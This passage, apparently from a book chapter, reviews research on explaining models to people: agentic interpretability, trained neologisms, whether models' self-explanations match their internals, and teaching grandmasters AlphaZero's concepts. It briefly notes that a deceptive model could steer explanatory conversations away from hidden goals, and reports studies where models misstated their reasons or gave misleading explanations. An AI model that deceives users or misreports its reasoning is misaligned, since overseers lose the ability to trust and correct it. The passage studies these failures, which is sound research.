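*When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) comes closer to this in finance. Its autoencoder rewrites an image model's representation of stock charts, 384 numbers per chart, as 16,384 features. The researchers identified the features most related to later returns, inspected the top 100, and kept the 30 that were consistently active across 50 representative charts. They did not use a list of chart patterns to guide the selection. GPT-5.6 wrote a short description of each of the 30 features and sorted them into 11 recurring visual patterns. The other 70 got no description;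 some may be noise, and others may track something real that does not look like any one pattern.

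## Asking the model to explain what it sees

An analyst who wants to read a language model through its features needs the model's weights, a second network to extract the features, and labels for them. Most analysts have none of these, but they can ask the model questions. In 2025, Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model teaches its user about itself through conversation. This can work only if words exist for what the model has to explain and its explanations are true.

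### The model as a teacher

In this proposal, the model keeps track of what the user knows and where she is confused, and uses this to decide what to explain next. Its record may be just the earlier conversation or an explicit map of what she has understood. The model also offers examples and clarifications she didn't ask for. Over many turns, she develops her own understanding of how the model behaves.

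The proposal's examples are hypothetical. In one, a version of AlphaZero that can talk helps a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play. It introduces a new concept under an invented name, sets puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, and uses his answers to find the gaps in his understanding. A credit model could teach in a similar way, with an analyst trying to pick which of ten company filings raised the model's estimate of default risk. If she picked one that merely sounds gloomy, the model might show her two filings that differ only in tone and get the same estimate.

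Kim and colleagues accept that conversation is a poor way to get a complete explanation, because it covers only what the two sides happen to raise and a deceptive model could steer it away from what matters. For high-stakes safety work, such as checking a model for hidden goals, they recommend inspecting the model's internals instead. They accept incomplete explanations elsewhere because they value people's understanding for its own sake and worry that people will fall behind as models improve. They also think most current models are cooperative enough to teach people, though this may not last.

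A conversation is also hard to audit. Two validators at a bank could question the same model and understand it differently, whereas both would see the same bar chart of attributions. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a summary that people can check and correct. They would test whether the user has learned anything with forward simulation on new examples. If nobody can compute the right answers, they would check whether the user improves at the task itself, which a chess player's rating might show, for example.

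They also concede that models have little insight into their own behavior. They compare models to native speakers, who produce grammatical sentences but struggle to teach the rules. They suggest that the user ask what the model would do with a slightly different input, so that the user and the model can work out the rule together.

### Words that people do not have

Teaching people what a model perceives also requires vocabulary. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines categorize the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit tracks what they mean by sentiment, and a feature called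 Financial Distress can mislead them in the same way. A new label, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, would remind them that they still have to find out how the two concepts differ.

A successful word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A full list of a network's weights is too detailed to reuse, while the remark that AlphaZero will sacrifice pieces for a better position is too vague to predict a move. Words can also be combined. For example, someone who knows which answers a model rates highly can ask for one that is good in that sense but short.

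One objection to coining new words is that people can describe a new concept with a longer phrase made of existing ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim grant that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that communication would suffer, as it would if we had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, and bond traders would not want to replace "convexity" with a paragraph of algebra. But it doesn't support the claim in the paper's title that our existing vocabulary is insufficient, because if a long description is always possible, existing words are enough, though slower to use.

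Another objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts without help. They answer that a model that outperforms people is likely to draw distinctions that people don't. Their example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts. The general concept behind the move, if there is one, is still not understood. A name for that concept would let players discuss it, but they would still have to learn what it means.

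### Training a word and checking its meaning

A language model first converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a new word to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, so the model behaves as it did before whenever the word is absent.

They used this method to study what Gemma counts as a good answer. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers. Training then adjusted the new word's embedding so that using the word in a request made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. The gap is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. In the example they print, Gemma responded effusively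 when asked for a "good" answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe, and refused when asked for a "not good" one.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask the model what its new words meant. They trained one word for each of seven simple concepts, using 2,100 examples per concept. If E is the new word's embedding, x a question that includes the word, y⁺ an answer that shows the concept and y⁻ the model's ordinary answer, training finds

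min over E of the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where the loss L falls as y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻. For the word trained on incorrect answers, the model wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". It had never seen a description of the word.

The model could make up such a description, so Hewitt and colleagues check it with *plug-in evaluation*. They replace the new word with the description and measure whether the model behaves the same way. For example, Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences without any instruction, and the training examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for this word. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8 sentences, which is (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 65% of the way to the training examples' average. The table gives the same measure for the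 main experiment.

| Concept | Trained word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well, although a second model, Gemini, wrote them by summarising Gemma's replies to twelve questions. The description that scored 127% was an instruction to reply with random words, strings of characters or misspellings. Following it would certainly produce wrong answers, but most wrong answers look nothing like that. A description can therefore pass the test by causing the behaviour without describing the concept accurately.

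A description can also pass this test without meaning anything to a person. The word "lack" shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers too, from a median of 37 sentences to 4, yet nobody would guess that "a lack answer" means a short one. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. To show that a person has understood a new word, researchers would have to give her the description and ask her to predict which answers the word produces.

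The seven concepts were also already familiar to people. A harder concept was whether Gemini gave an answer a higher probability than a reference answer, which no reader could see. With a trained word, the model produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. That experiment tested whether people could request the property, not whether they could learn to recognise it. The researchers also did not let the model use the new words in its own answers, so communication went only one way.

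### The model's stated reasons and the brain scan

An analyst is more likely to ask about one forecast than about a new word. Chen and colleagues tested whether the reasons Gemma gives for its economic forecasts match the features that contributed to them. They showed it each *Wall Street Journal* article with their list of 46 topics and asked it to select the relevant topics, give them weights that added up to 100, and make a forecast. They then averaged each topic's weights over the sample.

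For each of the fourteen economic quantities, the researchers calculated the correlation between Gemma's importance ratings for the 46 topics and the topics' average contributions according to the brain scan. A correlation near 1 would mean that the topics with the highest ratings were also the ones that contributed most.

The stated weights only partly matched the measured contributions. For four quantities, the correlation was not statistically significant: state and local government consumption, residential investment, the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds, and the three-month Treasury bill rate, which Gemma also forecast worst. With only 46 topics, a correlation of about 0.25 is significant at the 10% level, the loosest that Chen and colleagues use, so in those four cases the stated weights accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in the measured contributions. Some of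 the other ten correlations were substantial, but even a significant correlation can leave most of the variation unexplained.

The abstract calls this a "stark disconnect", but the main text describes partial agreement and calls even that remarkable. The main text seems closer to the results, though problems with the comparison could bias them in either direction.

The measured contributions and the stated weights come from different prompts. The first asked only for a one-letter forecast, while the second displayed the topics and had Gemma write its weights before its forecast. Gemma may have weighed the topics differently under the two prompts, so the stated weights could differ from the measured contributions even if both were accurate.

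The averaging could also create a mismatch. Suppose Leverage pushes a forecast up by 2 for one article and down by 2 for another in the same month. The brain scan adds these effects before taking the absolute value, so Leverage's contribution for the month is zero. Stated weights are always positive and cannot cancel, so Gemma's report would look wrong even if it correctly gave Leverage a weight of 30 both times.

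However, a model could get a high correlation without any knowledge of its own workings. Anyone who has studied economics would guess that GDP matters more than short selling for a forecast of consumption. The study would need a baseline in which an economist, or another language model, assigned the weights without seeing Gemma's forecasts. Without that baseline, the study still gives researchers good reason not to use stated weights in place of measured ones, but it can't show how often Gemma misreports its reasons.

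### Whether explanations help people predict

We can also test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, which doesn't require an accurate reading of the model's internals. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues showed five other language models a question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict that model's answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The questions came from tables of real data on subjects such as heart disease, income and the results of a bank's marketing campaign.

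Their measure is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, it removes 0.08 / 0.30 = 27% of the errors. Across the 18 models tested, the figure ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

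However, between 5% and 15% of cases were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, which someone who had read only the first answer would have had no reason to expect.

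In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the problem was mostly poor explanation of how the models used the most relevant facts, not concealed social bias. The readers in these tests were language models, so the same explanations could help a human analyst more or less than they helped those readers.

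Larger models may explain their own answers better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could propose a small edit to an input that would change their own answer. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found improvement with size in one family of open models and signs of it in another, but no clear trend among commercial models.

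Fluency and candour are poor guides to which explanations to believe. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age from writing. Once told the correct answers, DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping. Yet in blind sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. Models' reports about their own state can be unreliable too. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* found that these reports changed when a situation was framed differently, even though the state was functionally the same.

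### What a model can put into words

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that language models' self-explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection, because the models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides evidence that this claim is too strong. It found that the reports of Anthropic's Claude models depend on their internal states, but only on a small part of them.

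To find that part, they measured how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces, now or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂(final-layer state) / ∂(state at this layer).

Averaging over many texts isolates a state's tendency to make the model produce a word, whatever the context. Together, J and the model's final step, which turns its state into scores for words, give each word in the vocabulary a direction in activation space. Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The *J-space* is the part of activation space that combinations of so few directions can reach.

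In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

They then split the model's representations of concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of a representation's variance. Yet swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest with equal force did so in 5%. When they also blocked the new concept from re-entering the J-space, the second rate fell to zero.

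A model can also use a distinction that does not appear in its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not among the strongest J-space readings. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" was among the strongest readings while Claude processed the same passage. A question can change which concepts are available to report. If an analyst asks for a forecast and then asks for the reason, the explanation may draw on concepts that played little part in the forecast.

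The method is less useful for machine-only concepts because each of its directions corresponds to a single item in the model's vocabulary. It can miss a concept that takes a phrase to express, such as a covenant waiver, and it has no direction for a concept without a name. The results also come from one company's models and may not hold for Gemma.

### An analyst asks why a forecast rose

Suppose a language model reads an article about a firm and raises its forecast of profit growth from 4% to 6%. An analyst asks why. The model replies that the firm has refinanced its debt at a lower rate, which will reduce its interest costs. She confirms that the article mentions the refinancing and that the economics is right. This explanation is already better than Gemma's explanation of Treasury bill rates in 2008, which got the direction backwards.

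She now knows that the refinancing would be a good reason to raise the forecast, but not whether it caused the model to raise it. The article also quotes a jubilant chief executive, and that quote could have caused the increase.

The easiest check is to edit the article. She first runs the original several times because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out, a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Suppose the forecasts fall between 5.8% and 6.2%. With only the sentence about refinancing removed, the forecast is 5.9%. With only the quote removed, it is 4.1%. The refinancing made almost no difference, and the quote accounts for nearly all of the rise. The model's answer therefore contains two errors that *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) names. Citing the refinancing, which had no real influence, is a false attribution, and leaving out the quote is an omission.

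These edits explain one forecast. The analyst can test whether she has learned anything general from the conversation by predicting the direction of the model's forecasts for 200 new articles. If she gets 155 right, and a similar colleague who has not talked to the model gets 140, the conversation has prevented about 15 of 60 errors, or 25%. The most useful test articles are ones where the stated reason and the tone suggest opposite forecasts, such as a gloomy article about a refinancing. If she believes the model's explanation, she will predict a rise for an article like that and often be wrong.

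The chief executive's quote may have affected the forecast through its cheerful tone or through something it revealed about the business. Deleting the quote removes both, but steering can test the tone separately. With access to the model's activations and a suitable autoencoder, she can keep the quote and lower a positive-sentiment feature to its level in the version without the quote. If the forecast falls to about 4%, and lowering an unrelated feature by the same amount doesn't change it, the tone is the likelier cause. Users of commercial models usually don't have access to the activations, so they have to rely on edited articles and their own predictions.

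## Concepts that only the machine has, and whether experts can be taught them

Chess teachers often use examples to teach ideas that are hard to put into words. The student works through a dozen positions on one theme until she starts to notice it in her own games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used this approach to teach four of the world's best players concepts from inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program.

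Schut and colleagues describe the task with two sets, H for what people represent and M for what the machine represents. The overlap, M ∩ H, includes ideas such as the value of controlling the centre of the board. H − M contains what only people know, for example that a difficult position may lead a human opponent to blunder. M − H contains the machine-only concepts. They argue that most interpretability research tries to fit M into the overlap. Chen and colleagues did this when they imposed a list of 46 economic topics on Gemma's features.

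These sets are a simplification. Players differ in what they know, so a concept can be new to one grandmaster and familiar to another. M − H covers both ideas that nobody had and unusual ways of combining ideas that everybody has. It leaves out any advantage that comes from calculating faster, because a person can't learn that. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a player lacked a concept or missed a calculation.

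### What the argument needs

The case for learning from M − H rests on five premises:

1. Such concepts exist, so the machine's advantage is not all speed.
2. Researchers can isolate one of them from everything else the machine represents.
3. Examples can convey it to a person.
4. The learner can check whether she has understood it correctly.
5. It stays true while she is learning it.

Chess readily provides the last two, since a player can try an idea against an engine as often as she likes and the rules will be the same next year. Neither is safe to assume in markets. The AlphaZero experiment can test only the first three.

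The idea of learning from models in this way predates the experiment. In a 2019 essay, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described *microscope AI*. Developers would train a model to predict some part of the world, look inside it to find out what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves instead of letting the model act. A fund that did this would train a model on returns, work out what the model tracked, switch it off and have its analysts trade on what they had learned. The proposal appealed to Hubinger and Olah mainly for safety, because a model that never acts has fewer ways to do harm. The drawback is that people lose the model's speed and get only as much of its knowledge as they can read.

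The essay also reports Olah's conjecture about how the readability of models changes as they improve. Very simple models are easy to read. Olah expected somewhat better ones to be harder, because their concepts are confused, and models near human ability to be easier again, because their concepts are crisp and familiar. Beyond human ability, he expected concepts to become more and more alien. If he is right, models become harder to read just as M − H becomes more valuable. AlphaZero plays far better than any person, so it is a more direct test of the last part of the conjecture than the six vision models that Colin and colleagues compared.

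### Searching AlphaZero for a concept

AlphaZero has two main parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, and ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones.

Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero preferred a line because of some concept, and that the concept is a direction in the network's activations. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same step of a rejected line. They look for the vector v that solves

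minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The condition requires the concept to score at least as high along the chosen line as along the rejected one. If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, and keeping it small tends to set most of them to zero. As written, the condition allows every entry of v to be zero, so any working version has to exclude that case, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the two scores.

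Suppose a layer has three units and we require a gap of 2. At the first step, the activations are (3, 2, 0) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 1) on the rejected one. At the second, they are (4, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 1). The vector (1, 1, 1) meets the condition, with scores of 5 against 3 at the first step and 6 against 4 at the second. The vector (1, 0, 0) also meets it, with 3 against 1 and 4 against 2. The method picks (1, 0, 0) because its entries add up to 1 instead of 3. The second and third units get a weight of zero because each was higher on the chosen line at one step and lower at the other.

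The real problem is much less constrained. In the layer the researchers relied on most, the vector has 16,384 entries, one for each activation, but a line of five or ten positions sets few conditions on them. Some vector will nearly always fit, even if it has nothing to do with why AlphaZero chose the line. To narrow the possibilities, the researchers compared each chosen line with several rejected ones that branched off at different depths, and used only rejected lines that AlphaZero had rated clearly lower or explored clearly less. They also restricted the search to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero probably learned a concept late if it explains such a disagreement.

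The researchers first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. They found a vector from some of the labelled examples and checked how often the condition held on the rest. In the main layer, it held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes from a standard test suite, and 76% for concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. As few as ten examples were often enough for the pieces. Steering AlphaZero along the vector for a strategic theme also made it better at puzzles on that theme, and the improvement was largest with vectors that had done well in the first check. So the method can find directions that affect play. But a new concept has no labels to check against, so the researchers needed filters.

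### Two filters

The first filter tests whether a candidate concept can be taught to another network. The student is a version of AlphaZero from earlier in training, when its top move matched the final version's on fewer than 20% of the positions for that concept. The researchers collected prototypes, which are positions that show the concept strongly, and trained the student on them to give moves the same probabilities as the final version. Then they counted how often the two versions chose the same move on prototypes the student had not seen.

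Any extra training from a stronger player might help the student, so the researchers trained other copies of it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they show, students taught with prototypes learned the concept faster, and improved more on it than on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter asks whether a concept is new to people. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games through the network, and found a set of basic directions for each collection. If u^a are the directions from AlphaZero's games and u^h those from human games, the novelty score of v is

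min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ^h‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ^a‖².

Each term is the error that remains after rebuilding v as closely as possible from one set of directions. A positive score means that directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the concept with less error than directions from human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

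Both filters' names are slightly misleading. A candidate fails the first if it is either noise or a real concept that the student can't learn from a few examples. If Olah is right about alien concepts, some may be among the 97.6% that failed. The filter also selects for what another neural network can learn, and Schut and colleagues point out that this may differ from what a person can learn.

The novelty filter measures how AlphaZero's network represents the games people play, not what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent, so it would be rare in human games. The network had also trained only on its own games, and it might represent positions from those games in more detail for that reason alone. The researchers' evidence that M − H exists has the same weakness. In the main layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent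 directions and human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%, although the raw positions varied slightly more in the human games. This is a hint that AlphaZero's play contains something extra, but it doesn't establish whether people lack it.

### Four grandmasters and fifty-two puzzles

The human test had three phases. In the first, each grandmaster suggested a move for each puzzle in a set. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line and some of its alternatives, but no explanation in words. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though the results do not link scores to names.

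Schut and colleagues report percentages, which make the study look bigger than it was. Each player got four puzzles for each of three or four concepts in every phase, so 12 or 16 puzzles a phase. The counts follow from that:

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per phase | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
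| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |
| All | 52 | 13 (25%) | 24 (46%) |

The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. Nearly half the total gain comes from the first, who started from zero and so could not have done worse. If the answers were independent and the two sets of puzzles equally hard, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 13 and 24 only a few per cent of the time. Without the first grandmaster, the gain is from 13 to 19 out of 40, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

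Scores can improve for reasons unrelated to the concepts, which is a bigger worry than chance. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty could vary. By the third phase, the players had also spent hours practising on an unusual kind of puzzle and knew that the obvious move was often wrong. They had read a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions, so they might have picked up its general tendency to choose slow manoeuvres over direct attacks, which would help with any concept.

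A control group could have separated these explanations. The study had one for the student networks (copies trained on random positions) but not for the grandmasters. In a repeat of the study, half the players could learn from prototypes and the other half from unrelated positions in AlphaZero's games, and the order of the puzzles could be swapped for some players in each group. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) uses a related design for two familiar tactics, forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins (attacks on a piece that shields a more valuable one). All the learners saw the best moves, but one group got no explanation, another got an explanation with no useful information, and a third got one they could act on.

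The scoring is also a problem, because an answer counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's own move. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero played a pawn move that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", objecting that other moves were just as safe and gave a human opponent a chance to go wrong. In another drawn position, the grandmaster considered two moves, and the researchers accept that both were as good as AlphaZero's. Players could lose marks in such positions for moves that were equal or better in practice. They also lost marks when they wrote down AlphaZero's move in the third phase but then played something else, which the researchers say happened often. The scores could therefore understate what the players learned about chess, or overstate it if they mainly learned to guess AlphaZero's moves.

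### A concept learned and a concept missed

The clearest success concerns a concept that combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead put the bishop on g5, where a black pawn could chase it away by advancing to h6, and only then moved it to e3. The resulting position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that the black pawn is one square further forward, which weakens the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move.

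The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept in the first phase and two of four in the third. The answers to those two were a bishop move that forces a black rook into a passive position and a bishop move that stops a pawn advance. Neither repeats anything from the lesson, so the grandmaster can't have just remembered the solutions. But both are quiet bishop moves, like AlphaZero's move to g5, so a player who had learned only to consider quiet bishop moves might also have found them.

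The failure involves a concept in which AlphaZero accepts having less material in return for more space. In the first phase, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance in one puzzle but missed a queen move that was part of the plan. In the third phase, AlphaZero was again behind in material and pushed a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could keep the extra material with a rook move. AlphaZero's calculations continued with two more pushes of the same pawn, because the rook was badly placed. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably did not learn the concept, and that it may be inherently difficult or need more examples. The concept also tends to leave the king exposed, and players learn early to get the king to safety.

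To find out what the two concepts consist of, the researchers compared the concepts' vectors with those of concepts that people have named. The first was most strongly linked to space and recapturing material, and the second to active rooks and, negatively, to king safety. Every chess player knows these ideas. AlphaZero seems to weigh them differently, so that it will leave its king in the centre, or switch its attack from one side of the board to the other, when a person would not consider it. If most of M − H is like this, people may need few new concepts, but they would have to unlearn some rules about when the old ones apply. That might be harder for someone who has relied on those rules for thirty years.

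*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, offers another explanation for the players' mistakes. People often know a concept and spot it in a position, but play something else because they miss a critical move several steps later. On this view, the grandmaster may have understood that a bishop on g5 provokes a pawn move, but not calculated as far as the queen sacrifice. Schut and colleagues themselves say that provoking a pawn move this way is a familiar idea, and that the potentially new element is the sacrifice it prepares.

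The existing scores can't rule this out, because finding the best move requires both the concept and calculation. Forward simulation of the concept would test it separately from calculation. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the learner predicts whether "superhuman chess concept 23" is present on a new board. A learner who recognises the concept would pass even if they calculate badly, but one who has only become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves would probably fail.

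The positions could also be less familiar. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) tests whether chess-playing networks represent six human concepts, such as control of the centre. It uses 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces, so memorised openings are useless but strategic principles still hold. The study tests machines for human concepts, but similar positions could test whether a person had learned a machine's concept or only the positions where it usually appears.

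The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the human study as preliminary and the result as a proof of concept, which seems fair. Strong players could follow AlphaZero's plans and usually appreciated them once they saw them, which counts against the idea that everything beyond human ability is too alien for people to understand. It is much less certain that the players learned concepts they did not already have.

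### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger, unplanned test. Professionals have studied superhuman programs for a decade, and most of their games are on record. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was a *shoulder hit* on the fifth line from the edge of the board, but Go players learn to play that move on the third or fourth. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls that players thought the operator might have made a mistake, and says the move is now part of Go knowledge. He also describes how a later program, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some with its own, which changed what professionals play.

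This is good evidence for the first premise, even though it comes from someone who helped build the programs. It is weaker evidence that people understand what they adopted. A professional can memorise a corner sequence without knowing why it works, just as a trader can copy a successful fund's positions. The lack of understanding shows when the opponent plays a move that the memorised sequence doesn't cover.

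Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used the timing of two releases to study what helped players learn. From March 2016, professionals could study the moves AlphaGo had played. From October 2017, they also had open-source programs such as Leela Zero, which show the chance of winning after any move and how the program would reply to it. The researchers collected about 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals had made between 2014 and 2020, and computed for each one

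gap = V(position after the AI's move) − V(position after the player's move),

where V is the AI's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the AI's move would give a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average was 3.49 points and the median 1.68, so a minority of bad moves accounted for much of the loss. Unlike the scoring in the AlphaZero study, this measure gives a player nearly full credit for a move that is nearly as good.

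Shin and colleagues find that players improved after the open-source programs appeared, and conclude that seeing an AI's reasoning helps people more than seeing its actions. The result fits that explanation, but the programs' release changed other things too. Players could now get an answer for any position instead of waiting for AlphaGo's games, so they had far more moves to copy. Another year and a half had also passed, giving them more time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. And the "reasoning" consists of winning chances and continuations, so a player who sees that a move loses four points still has to work out why.

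We can't tell understanding from imitation by the gap alone. In their second study, the researchers used the same measure to detect cheating in a match between professionals, where one player had secretly followed an AI. That player's moves were closer to the AI's without any learning. Looking at where in the game the improvement occurs would help. Opening positions recur, so a player can prepare them, but almost every middlegame is new. Smaller gaps in the middlegame, in honest games and from positions of similar difficulty, would be much harder to explain by memory.

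Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, look at whole games, but they measure style rather than quality. They divide each position into groups of stones and contested areas. Then they place a stone at random and record how this changes the forecast by KataGo, a strong open-source program, of who will control each part of the board. After many repetitions, they link the parts whose forecasts tend to change together, giving more weight to links between nearby parts. They define *tension* as the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of links. It is high when many parts of the board depend on one another and a single move could affect several fights.

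Professionals after 2016 kept tension higher than earlier professionals did, and closer to Leela Zero's level. But high tension isn't a sign of skill. Beginners have more of it than masters, and random play has the most for much of the game, because both leave weak groups all over the board. So the researchers also compared the distance between successive moves and the number of stones captured. On those measures, modern professionals were close to the engines and far from beginners.

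The timing fits the study's title less well. Tension was roughly flat from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. It peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high since. Cerioli and colleagues note that the early rise coincides with programs such as Crazy Stone. But those programs could not yet beat professionals in even games, so it isn't clear what professionals would have learned from them, and some of the trend may have nothing to do with AI.

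Modern Go professionals also don't seem to be copying simple habits. They play slightly closer to the previous move than players did before 2016, and more often in contact with enemy stones, while the most extreme group of engines stands out for doing the opposite. They could still have reached these tense positions by memorising engine openings. In balanced games, their error rates climb steadily through the late middlegame, while the engines' stay low. The researchers take this to mean that people have learned to play more complex positions but still find them hard to handle. Earlier work they cite is also mixed. It links AI to better and more original moves, as one would hope to see if players understood the engines' ideas, but also to convergence on fewer patterns, which copying would produce.

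### Changing the representation instead of the person

*Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) describes how to train a machine to present information in a form people can already use, whereas the work discussed so far requires people to adapt to the machine. A network φ turns an input x into a short list of numbers, and a fixed program draws those numbers as a picture, which a person uses to make a decision. Training adjusts φ so that people decide correctly, regardless of how well the machine itself could decide from the same numbers.

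Training requires knowing how a small change to the picture would change a person's decision, and nobody has a formula for that. The researchers therefore train a second network, ĥ, to imitate people's answers. They adjust φ until ĥ gets more answers right, show people the new pictures, retrain ĥ on their answers, and repeat. ĥ only has to be accurate enough near the current pictures to show which changes to φ are likely to help.

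In the first experiment, 12 computer science students looked at three-dimensional clouds of points drawn flat on a screen. Seen from the right angle, each cloud formed an X or an O. Average accuracy rose from 68% with the initial view to 91% after the network had adjusted the angle four times, even though nobody told the students which answers were right. A classifier could be perfectly accurate on an initial view that people couldn't make sense of, so a representation can contain all the information a classifier needs for the task and still be unreadable to people.

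In another experiment, simulated doctors knew how long each patient had waited before coming to hospital. The model lacked this information, so it used race and income as rough substitutes. A doctor who then adjusted the model's estimate for waiting time counted part of it twice, much as players in Bauer and colleagues' investment game seem to have done with competitiveness. When the doctors always did this, accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 89.0% for the model alone. Accuracy rose to 100% with a model trained to account for the doctors' habits, which could leave the adjustment for waiting time to them. Real doctors are less predictable than the simulated ones, but a loan officer who has met the applicant is in a similar position.

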